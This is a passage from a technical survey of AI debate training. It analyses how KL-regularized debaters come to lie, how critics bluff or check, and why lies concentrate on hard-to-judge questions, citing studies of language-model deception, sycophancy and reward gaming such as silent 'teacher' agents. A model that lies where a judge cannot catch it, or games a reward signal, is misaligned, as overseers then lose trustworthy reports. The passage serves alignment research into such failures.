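Alternating full best replies converges in this game but can fail to converge in others. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proves that such replies converge from any starting point if the temperature is high enough relative to the strength of the feedback between the players. For the proposer and critic above, the condition is β > 0.15. The guarantee doesn't cover the lower temperatures in the table, but the iteration still converges there when it starts from the reference policies. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that a related update rule in small zero-sum games converges stably within a range of settings and cycles endlessly outside it.

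Smaller steps avoid the problem. In the self-play method of Zhang and colleagues, each player moves the logarithms of its probabilities only part of the way toward its best reply. The fraction at step t, counting from zero, is 2/(t + 2), so the first step goes all the way and later steps cover less of the distance. They prove that the final pair of policies approaches the regularized equilibrium at any positive β, without the averaging over the whole run that many older methods for games require. After T steps, the total KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 16/(β²(T + 1)). This worst-case bound is loose. At β = 0.1, it takes 160,000 steps to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01, while the example above settles within a dozen rounds.

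Their analysis also implies that the previous section's lower bound on the probability of lying holds at every step of such a run, not only at the equilibrium.

These proofs concern players who can adjust each probability separately. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one network played both roles, so a change to one role could disturb the other. The researchers pitted proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later checkpoints. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently and no clear cycles appeared. These results are still compatible with an equilibrium, though comparing only neighboring checkpoints could miss a slow cycle.

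### The same problem in inspection games

The proposer and critic correspond to the citizen and inspector in what economists call the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) analyzes a version in which a citizen gains g from a crime and incurs a penalty p if caught, while an inspector loses k by inspecting and gains r for catching a criminal. Inspecting is worthwhile only if crime is common enough, and crime is worthwhile only if inspection is rare enough, so in equilibrium the citizen commits the crime with probability k/r and the inspector inspects with probability g/p. The paradox is that a harsher penalty makes inspection less frequent but does not change the crime rate.

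The political scientist George Tsebelis used this game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an adversary as a fixed risk. A trainer would make this mistake in the game above by putting the reference critic's checking rate of 50% into the odds formula. That gives a margin of 0.4 and a lying rate of 0.8% at β = 0.1, about a seventh of the equilibrium rate.

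Unlike in the classical inspection game, honesty in the debate game has a small advantage even against a bluffing critic, so lying disappears as β goes to zero. This advantage depends on the judge. If the judge accepts a lie 80% of the time when the critic bluffs, instead of 60%, the margin becomes 0.8c − 0.1. That is negative when the critic rarely checks, which makes the game a true inspection game. Even with no KL penalty, the proposer then lies 25% of the time and the critic checks 12.5% of the time. With the same reference policies as before, the proposer lies about 12% of the time at β = 0.1, 15% at 0.05 and 20% at 0.02. Lying becomes more common as β falls because the critic checks less, and this encourages lying more than the lower β discourages it.

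The paradox about penalties does not carry over to debate, because the two rewards add up to one, so the critic gains whatever a caught proposer loses. If the judge never accepted a lie that the critic had checked, instead of accepting it 20% of the time, the critic would have more to gain from checking, and the unpenalized lying rate would fall from 25% to 20%. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) found that fines also deterred people from non-compliance in a laboratory inspection game.

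Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to language models directly. A solver answers, and an auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. The equilibrium rate of good behavior is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

If the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.2 for a false alarm, the solver behaves well 75% of the time. Raising the false-alarm penalty to 0.8 lowers this to 50%, because the auditor becomes more reluctant to challenge the solver. The size of the solver's punishment doesn't affect these percentages, as in the classical game.

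Since no fixed rewards produced a stable, well-behaved equilibrium in their model, Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards during training. A controller chose among eight reward tables according to how well the resulting pair scored on held-out problems. They tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, using unit tests to check whether the code was correct. The share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while it ended near 60% under two sets of fixed rewards and when a solver was trained alone. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On a separate coding benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted fewer wrong programs than the solver trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

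### Critics that can recognize a lie

The loop between honesty and checking depends on the critic having to decide whether to check before it knows what it will find. If the critic could recognize a lie without checking, it would expose the lies and bluff against the honest answers, no matter how rare lies were. With the same payoffs and references and β = 0.1, such a critic checks 98% of lies and 12% of honest answers. The margin is then 0.52, and the proposer lies 0.24% of the time instead of 5.7%.

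Real critics probably fall between the two cases. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic to label its solutions right or wrong, with the true answers as the reward. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, so it already had much of the needed ability. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer's side, on five pairings of models and tasks. Debate improved the judge's accuracy on three of them, and only where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could after reading only the proposer's opening. The judge also had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify instead of repeating it. Where either condition fails, checking adds little to the margin, and the 0.6c term is too large.

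A trainer could also stop the critic from adapting. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies inspectors with a limited number of visits, and notes that if the inspector can commit to its equilibrium strategy in advance, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. In the proposer–critic game, freezing the critic at its reference rate of 50% would hold lying to 0.8% at β = 0.1. But the example fixes the acceptance probabilities, whereas a real proposer can learn to make kinds of errors that a frozen critic misses. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a frozen critic worked no better than training without one.

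### Paying the critic for accuracy

The critic bluffs because it is rewarded for rejections. Suppose it is instead rewarded when the judge accepts an honest answer or rejects a lie. If the answer is honest, checking gives the critic a reward of 0.9 and bluffing gives 0.7. If the answer is a lie, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. When the proposer lies with probability q, the advantage of checking is therefore 0.2 + 0.2q, which is positive even if the proposer never lies. At β = 0.1, the critic checks 88% of the time and the proposer lies 0.08% of the time, about a seventieth of the rate with the adversarial reward. At β = 0.05, the probability of lying falls to about one in two million.

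The critic's interests are no longer exactly opposed to the proposer's, so the uniqueness proof for zero-sum games does not apply. This example still has only one equilibrium, because the two reply curves slope in opposite directions. There can be several when each player's choice reinforces the other's. Wang gives a simple example with two options in which one equilibrium splits into three when the temperature drops below 0.5, and where the players end up then depends on where they start. Lying still has a positive probability in every equilibrium, however many there are. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, note that with an entropy bonus, every equilibrium gives each option a positive probability, whatever the payoffs and the number of players.

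An accuracy reward works only if checking is worthwhile even when nobody lies. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proves that an honest prover and a verifier that is never fooled form a Nash equilibrium when the verifier is rewarded for accuracy, but the proof doesn't account for the effort of checking. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves a contrasting result about blockchains, where verifiers confirm other people's computations. If verifying takes effort and an honest proof always passes, no reward scheme has a pure equilibrium in which everyone is honest. When nobody cheats, a verifier does best to report success without checking, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. A critic rewarded for accuracy escapes this dilemma only because its checks make the judge more likely to accept honest answers. If the judge accepted honest answers just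 as readily without a check, and checking took any effort, the critic's incentive to check would fade as lies became rarer.

A larger obstacle is that this reward, like a ban on lies, requires someone to know the right verdict. Even when the right verdict was available, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic rewarded for leading the judge to it improved only slowly, although a critic rewarded for its own labels had learned well. They suggest that the judge was too noisy, or that it changed its initial judgment too rarely.

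Planting errors requires less knowledge of the truth. Several blockchain systems insert deliberate mistakes so that verifiers always have something to find, an idea Zhao and colleagues build on. In debate, a trainer could replace some of the proposer's answers with known falsehoods before the critic sees them. In the proposer–critic game with its original adversarial reward and β = 0.1, if 30% of the answers are planted, the critic checks 46% of the time and the proposer's own lying falls from 5.7% to 1.0%. The planted lies would have to resemble the proposer's real ones, or the critic could learn to recognize them and bluff against everything else.

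## What the reference policy contributes

In each example so far, all lies had the same expected reward, so only how often the reference policy lies mattered. A real question has many false answers, and a judge rejects some far more readily than others, so it also matters which lies the reference policy tells.

### One blatant lie and five subtle ones

Adding up the optimal policy's probabilities over all dishonest answers gives

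π(dishonest) = Σ_dishonest ρ(y) exp( u(y)/β ) / Σ_all ρ(y) exp( u(y)/β ).

Suppose the reference policy gives honest answers a total probability of 0.8, one blatant lie 0.15, and five subtle lies 0.01 each, so the false mass is 0.2, as in earlier examples. The judge favors the truth over the blatant lie by 0.5, but over each subtle lie by only 0.1, perhaps because the subtle lies are nearly right, such as a sound argument with one wrong date. If we keep the weight of the honest answers at 0.8 and set β = 0.1, the blatant lie's weight falls from 0.15 to 0.15 × exp(−5), or about 0.001. The subtle lies' combined weight falls only from 0.05 to 0.05 × exp(−1), or about 0.018. Dividing the weight of all the lies by the total weight of all answers gives a lying probability of 2.4%, nearly all of it from the subtle lies.

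| β | Blatant lie | Subtle lies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.12% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.0008% | 0.84% | 0.84% |

If every lie had the same margin as the blatant lie, the debater would lie 0.17% of the time at β = 0.1. The average margin of the lies, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, is 0.4. Using that average in the odds formula gives 0.46%, which is also too low, at about a fifth of the true rate. As the temperature falls, the lies with the smallest margins come to make up most of the total probability of lying. If the judge could not tell one of the five subtle lies from the truth, that lie's margin would be zero, and the debater would lie at least 1.2% of the time at every temperature.

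A trainer who wants to clean up the reference policy should therefore start with the lies that the judge barely penalizes. Removing four of these subtle lies eliminates only a fifth of the false mass but lowers the probability of lying from 2.4% to 0.6%, whereas removing the blatant lie eliminates three quarters of the false mass and lowers it only to 2.2%.

### Why language models give falsehoods some probability

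*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model, which is pretrained to imitate a large body of text, makes false statements even if that text contains none. The paper shows that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier. Let there be V valid statements and E plausible errors. A test draws half its examples from the error-free training distribution and half uniformly from the errors, and the classifier accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. The test draws each particular error with probability 1/(2E), so the model generates any error that the classifier wrongly accepts more than twice as often as the test draws it. Wrongly rejected truths also count, because a model that gives them too little probability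 must put the rest somewhere else. Together these give

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives them. Standard pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's fit to the text.

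Misclassification is unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. With a share of 20%, a hundred million examples and a perfectly calibrated model, their exact bound is about 18%. Models also err when they are too simple for the task, when a question is computationally intractable or unlike anything in training, and when the training text itself is wrong, since text written by people includes their misconceptions and lies.

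Errors are not inevitable for every system. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never be wrong, though it would be a badly calibrated model of language. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of errors after pretraining largely on benchmarks that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework that counts a model as hallucinating if it gives any positive probability to statements outside the distribution of its training documents. Every full-support model hallucinates by that definition, so how much probability a model gives such statements is more informative than whether it gives them any.

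These results concern incorrect answers, which need not be lies, but a debater trained from such a model could still give them.

### Error and dishonesty before reinforcement learning

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. The base models' most likely answers were wrong on 42% to 54% of the questions, but only 0.2% to 0.5% of all their answers were confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average probability of at least 95% per token. For the instruction-tuned versions, 52% to 62% of answers were wrong and 2.5% to 9.3% were confident errors. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but without it confident errors were still at least four times as common as in the base models.

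This matters for debate because the reference is usually an instruction-tuned model. If it gives each token of a five-token false answer a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.77. Even if the reference gave all its remaining probability to the truth, a debater with a margin of 0.5 and β = 0.1 would still give that false answer 2.3% of the time. If the reference gave false answers a total probability of only 0.2, the debater would give one 0.17% of the time. An average error rate over many questions is therefore a poor guide to the residual on questions where the reference is confidently wrong.

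In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models hold conversations, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Without being told to deceive, the models were deceptive in about 26% of turns, and those trained on human feedback averaged 43%. A task like this rewards persuasion, as debate does, so these figures may be closer to a debater's initial rate of deception than figures from factual quizzes.

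In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how pretraining text affects such tendencies. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks. After ordinary pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. On questions that no synthetic document was written for, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical later training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rate was still 34% without the added documents and 9% with them.

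If the reference policy's probability of lying fell from 45% to 9%, its odds of lying would fall by a factor of about eight. The debater's odds would fall by the same factor at every temperature, provided the margins stayed the same. With the original reference policy and β = 0.1, a trainer would need to increase the margin by 0.21 to get the same improvement.

### Training the reference on honest data

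A reference policy trained only on honest data still assigns some probability to lies. For example, if a softmax chooses between one truth and one lie and is trained only on the truth, each gradient step widens the gap between their scores in proportion to the lie's remaining probability, so the steps get smaller as the lie becomes less likely. The lie's probability eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and reaches zero only if the gap becomes infinite.

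*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models, which often make false statements about politically sensitive topics in China. The models sometimes answer the same questions truthfully, so they evidently have the knowledge. Training on honesty data about unrelated topics was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers, but no technique eliminated the false ones.

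Fine-tuning can quickly make a model more or less honest. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning made models invent answers to questions they didn't know the answer to, and 60 training steps on honesty data reversed much of the damage. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), adding 1% of misaligned samples to the training data lowered the honesty score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by 25%. A trainer therefore has to check the honest data closely and measure the reference policy's honesty again after any further fine-tuning.

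It also helps if the starting model is good at defending the truth. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models on tasks such as judging whether a program has a bug. Calling the program correct always earned a reward b. Calling it buggy earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If the model can find such an input for a buggy program with probability p, honesty earns a higher average reward than bluffing that the program is correct when pr is greater than b. Across seven combinations of model and task, honesty never collapsed in a run where this condition held at the start. On one logic task, extra training before the main run raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At one reward ratio, all three runs from the improved model stayed honest, while none of the three from the original model did.

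The many-answer formula is more favorable to honesty. At a low enough temperature, the working inputs dominate the sum over honest answers, so honesty wins whenever r exceeds b, even if p is small. The experiments show that training can miss this optimum because bluffs get more reward early on than the average honest attempt, and can replace honest attempts before the model gets better at them.

### What full support allows and prevents

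The formula multiplies an answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward. A debater could therefore never learn an honest answer that its reference excludes. A reference with full support gives every answer positive probability, which removes this obstacle but also keeps the probability of every lie above zero.

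An honest answer that is very rare under the reference policy can be almost as unlikely to be given as one the policy excludes. The formula multiplies any answer's odds by at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of rewards. Suppose the only true answer has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of one, while every other answer has a reward of zero. At β = 0.1, the debater gives the true answer only about once in 45,000 attempts. At β = 0.05, it gives the true answer a third of the time. When the judge is right, lowering β therefore makes lies less likely and can make even very rare true answers common.

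In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues looked for this limit in models trained with automatically checked rewards. They sampled many answers to each question, often thousands, before and after training. One model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Training mostly made the models more reliable at producing answers they could already produce.

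An answer that no longer appears in samples may still be easy to bring back. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), reinforcement learning made some valid ways of solving arithmetic problems rare. When the researchers supplied just the opening of such a solution, the model completed it 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening. The study did not involve lies, but a suppressed lie might return in the same way if an opponent's argument or a user's question supplied its opening.

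### References that are already equilibria

Kubicek and colleagues' bound implies that debaters stay close to reference policies that are hard to exploit. If the reference policies form a Nash equilibrium of the unpenalized game, neither debater can gain by deviating from its own reference policy, so these policies are also the regularized equilibrium at every temperature.

In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) used the reference policy to choose among equilibria in small games that have many equally good ones. One was Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game in which the first player can bluff with the lowest card anywhere from never to a third of the time and still play an equilibrium strategy. Leal also measured exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies.

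| Reference policy | Median exploitability |
|---|---|
| Fixed at an equilibrium | 0.00000001 |
| Starts at an equilibrium, then follows the trained policy | 0.00005 |
| Fixed away from the equilibria | 0.08 to 0.25 |

Across five games, strategies ended within 0.002 of the requested probability on average when the reference was fixed at an equilibrium, and within 0.007 when the reference was updated. The reference mattered more than the starting point. In Kuhn poker, a policy that started with a bluffing rate of 5% and a reference of 30% ended at 30%, and one with the two rates swapped ended at 5%.

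With a fixed reference away from the equilibria, exploitability was 0.25, which is large for a game worth only about 0.056 to the second player. Weakening the penalty reduced exploitability to 0.085, but weakening it further made training unstable. Even good references sometimes failed. In one game, the requested probability was 0.32 but the result was 0.19, and in several others too large a step size prevented convergence. The games had at most twelve decision points, and Leal computed best replies exactly, which is impossible for language models. Leal relates the results to the KL penalty in language-model training but did not test them there.

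In the proposer–critic game, the unpenalized equilibrium has a proposer that never lies and a critic that always bluffs. References that played exactly this way would produce no lying at any temperature. A language model can only come close to such a reference, because it gives every response nonzero probability. If the proposer's reference lied 0.1% of the time instead of 30%, and the critic's reference still checked half the time, the proposer would lie 0.018% of the time at β = 0.1 instead of 5.7%.

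But low exploitability does not always mean honesty. In the version of the game where the judge favors a lie when the critic bluffs, the proposer lies 25% of the time without the penalty, but would lie only about 0.1% of the time with the nearly honest reference at β = 0.1. Here the reference is far from the equilibrium, and the penalty keeps the proposer more honest than the game alone would. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) likewise found that a strong enough penalty toward an honest reference kept models honest even though undetected lies earned more reward.

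Periodically updating the reference during training, as the ProRL recipe does, repeats the effect of the reward. With a constant margin, each full round of training multiplies the odds of lying by exp(−Δ/β). In the running example at β = 0.1, a second round would reduce lying from 0.17% to about 0.0011%. If the judge favored the lie, the updates would make lying more common just as quickly.

### When the reference imitates honest people

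Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy kept close to a reference model trained to predict what honest people write may still do things those people would never do.

KL divergences do not add up as distances do, which is part of the problem. Suppose the people never lie and the imitator lies 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the imitator is 0.01. A debater that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people.

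Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, halving the initial weight for each extra bit in the program that describes the hypothesis. For any hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts whatever maximizes the reward. No past data can distinguish the two. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, its weight is about a millionth of the first's. An agent can therefore switch to maximizing reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues. This divergence depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the reward. More training data increases it only extremely slowly, by making simple unprecedented events rarer.

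Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the reward at stake. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be about 1.4, more than a debater could gain in a single debate with rewards between zero and one. An agent that collects rewards over many steps could easily make up for it. The penalty is smaller for less unusual behavior. If a reference policy lies 0.1% of the time, a debater that always lies but keeps the relative odds of the lies the same has a divergence of log(1000), or 6.9, and a penalty of 0.69.

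Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited its total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens. The agents learned to say little or nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added little more. A language-model judge preferred the base model's conversations to those of the agents with a limit of 20 in about 89% of comparisons.

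The experiment supports only part of the theory, because it produced silence rather than lies and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. It does show that a modest total divergence is enough for a policy to adopt a simple behavior that a human teacher would hardly ever show. In debate, the danger is in questions where the judge favors a falsehood, because training then amplifies whatever probability the imitator gives to false answers.

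Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the people it imitates assigns to that action, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than the people to take a given action. If the people also never lie, a policy with finite divergence from the imitator never lies either. But the imitator would ask for help instead of giving many true but unfamiliar answers, and nobody had a practical way to build one when Cohen and colleagues wrote.

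*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead, though not as a reply to Cohen and colleagues. Policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained on the pessimistic reward did better without it. A debate trainer who could make the judge's reward similarly pessimistic might drop the KL penalty, which would also remove the guaranteed minimum probability of lying. The reward would then have to be pessimistic about the subtle lies that the judge now barely penalizes.

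## Whether the dishonesty concentrates on hard-to-judge questions

The margin differs from question to question, and the reference policy is wrong more often on some subjects than on others. The odds formula applies to each question separately, so a trained debater can have a low overall rate of lying but a high rate on a few questions.

### An example with easy, medium and hard questions

Suppose 90% of questions are easy to judge, with a margin of 0.8 and a reference false mass of 0.1. Another 9% are of medium difficulty, with a margin of 0.3 and a false mass of 0.3. The last 1% are hard, with a margin of 0.05 and a false mass of 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the rates of lying below are calculated from them with the odds formula.

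A class's share of all lies depends on how common its questions are and how often the debater lies on them. On hard questions, the reference policy has even odds of lying. At β = 0.1, those odds are multiplied by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, so the debater still lies 38% of the time. On medium questions the factor is exp(−3), and the debater lies 2.1% of the time. On easy questions it lies about once in 27,000 answers. Weighted by how common each class is, hard questions add 0.38 percentage points to the overall lying rate, medium ones 0.19 and easy ones 0.003.

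| β | Easy share of lies | Medium share | Hard share | Total lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 74% | 22% | 4% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 56% | 31% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 33% | 66% | 0.57% |
| 0.02 | about 0 | 0.002% | over 99.99% | 0.08% |

When the temperature β is very high, exp(−Δ/β) is close to one for every question, so the debater lies about as often as the reference does on each one. As β goes to zero, the ratio of medium-class lies to hard-class lies shrinks toward zero, roughly in proportion to exp(−(0.3 − 0.05)/β). The same holds for any class with a larger margin than the hardest one, so the class with the smallest positive margin ends up with nearly all the lies, however rare its questions are. The total amount of lying also goes to zero.

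How low β must be for the lies to concentrate on hard questions depends on how rare those questions are. In the example, hard questions overtake medium ones as a source of lies when β falls to about 0.14. If only one question in 10,000 were hard, with the difference added to the easy class, hard questions would account for about 2% of the lies at β = 0.1, but still more than 99% at β = 0.02.

As with the subtle lies in the previous section, averages are misleading. Using the average margin of 0.75 and the average false mass of 12.2% gives a predicted lying rate of 0.008% at β = 0.1, but the actual rate is about seventy times higher.

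### What is true by definition and what needs evidence

If "hard to judge" means "has a small margin", then it is a theorem that the optimal policy's dishonesty concentrates on hard-to-judge questions at low temperatures, and no experiment could refute it. If it means that experts find the question difficult, or that judges often get it wrong, the claim also requires evidence that such questions have small margins in a debate.

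The spread of margins relative to β also has to be measured. When the reference lies equally often on two questions, the debater's odds of lying on them differ by a factor of exp(difference in margin/β). If all margins lay between 0.45 and 0.55, this factor would be at most about 1.2 at β = 0.5, so the debater's lies would be distributed across questions much as the reference's are. At β = 0.02, the same spread would produce a factor of up to about 150.

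The concentration also depends on whether the reference has more false mass where judges are weak, as the example assumes. With a false mass of 0.2 on every question, the hard class's share of the lies would start at 1% and reach 53% at β = 0.1, compared with 66% in the original example. Most of the concentration in the example therefore comes from the margins.

### When the hard questions hold few of the lies

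A model may answer a question truthfully by default even if the answer is hard to judge. For example, it may know the melting point of an obscure compound and have no tendency to misstate it, even though the judge could not catch an error. If the reference policy put probability 0.01 on false answers to hard questions instead of 0.5, hard questions would account for only 3% of lies at β = 0.1. They would still account for nearly all lies as β approaches 0, reaching 99.9% at β = 0.02, but the total probability of lying would by then be below one in 100,000.

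The option to say "I don't know" can also make lies less likely. Suppose that on hard questions the reference lies half the time, tells the truth a quarter of the time and admits ignorance a quarter of the time. If the judge rewards the admission by 0.3 more than the lie, the debater lies on 8% of hard questions at β = 0.1, instead of 38%, and the share of all lies that occur on hard questions falls to 31%. But if the judge rewards the admission by 0.4 less than the lie, the debater lies 55% of the time. Judges would make this option useless if they penalized uncertainty, as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize do.

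Lies may also return to the easy questions if those are easy only because a critic checks the answers. In the proposer–critic game, the critic checks less as lies become rarer. If this reduced the margin on easy questions from 0.8 to 0.2, then at β = 0.1, 70% of the lies would be on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, and the overall rate of lying would rise to 1.9%.

### Questions on which the lie wins

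On questions with a negative margin, the reward itself favors lying. Suppose one question in a thousand has a margin of −0.1 and a false mass of 0.5. At β = 0.02, the debater lies on 99% of these questions, and they account for more than half of all lies in the example. Lowering β therefore cannot bring the overall rate of lying much below 0.1%.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents games in which this happens even though the judge reasons correctly from the facts it sees. In its "feature debate", a long list of features describes the world, and the question is about some function of them. Each debater gives an answer and then reveals N features, one at a time. The debaters cannot misreport a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge updates its belief by probability theory but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal.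 A debater's reward falls as its own answer gets further from the judge's final belief, and rises as its opponent's answer does.

They prove that such debates favor the truth whenever the answer depends on at most N features. With one more feature, optimal play can already lead to a wrong answer. One of their examples, which they call an unfair question, asks whether K conditions all hold. If all K hold, the honest debater has to reveal every one, while the dishonest debater only has to talk about something else.

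The margin for this case follows from their definitions. Suppose each condition holds with probability one half, all of them hold, and the debaters can answer only yes or no. After the honest debater has revealed N conditions, the judge's probability for "yes" is 1/2 raised to the number of conditions not yet revealed. With rewards rescaled to run from zero to one, the margin is that probability minus one half, whichever answer the opponent gives. The last column applies the odds formula with a false mass of 0.2 and β = 0.1.

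| Conditions beyond what one debater can reveal | Judge's final belief in the truth | Margin | Debater lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 91% |

Adding two conditions to the question can therefore turn a comfortably positive margin negative. A longer debate would restore the margin if the trainer knew how long the debate had to be.

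In other debates that Kovařík and Carey describe, the outcome stays uncertain until the end. If the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of features are present, any unrevealed feature could reverse the answer, and the judge's estimate stays at 50% until it has seen them all. A dishonest debater can also stall by pointing to an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then has to spend a turn pointing out the solution, and may run out of turns before making its own case.

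Unlike in these games, real debaters can make high-level claims, such as "all ten conditions hold", and let the opponent pick which condition to dispute, which might favor the truth. Irving and colleagues' case for debate relied on this, and Kovařík and Carey expect it to make debates shorter and to reward consistency. They also suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from favoring the truth. This can be checked without knowing the true answer.

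Outside debate, negative margins are common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. This shows that a reward that is higher for true answers on average can be higher for false ones on a large minority of questions. It is not an estimate for debate, because prompts with a mistaken user are a difficult sample and no critic pointed out the mistake.

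### How much a critic adds to the margin

Elasky and colleagues provide some of the best data on how a critic affects a weak judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, with tests or answer keys to establish which answers were right. The judge saw either the proposer's answer alone or the answer together with the critic's opening statement. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer.

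They report how the critic's opening changed the judge's acceptance of correct and of wrong answers. If acceptance is the reward, the difference between the two changes is the change in the average margin. The last column of the table gives this difference in percentage points.

| Debater and judge | Task | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
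| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

At β = 0.1, the gains in the first three rows would reduce a debater's odds of lying by a factor of 12 to 40. The last two critics, which were no better than their judges at spotting errors, would barely change those odds. These critics also made the judge less careful. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B checked the answer itself 67% of the time when it saw only the answer, but 16% of the time when it also saw the critic's opening.

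So how hard a question is to judge depends on the judge and the critic. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, yet the critic's opening raised its margin by a third of the full range. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger 122B model, the judge's score without a critic rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on macro-F1, which weighs correct and incorrect answers equally. With the critic's opening, both judges scored about 0.85, so the larger model added little.

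These are averages over whole datasets, so they do not show how many questions kept a small or negative margin. The debaters were also not trained against the judge, and such training made the critics in Kenton and colleagues' study more adversarial.

### What the judge already believes

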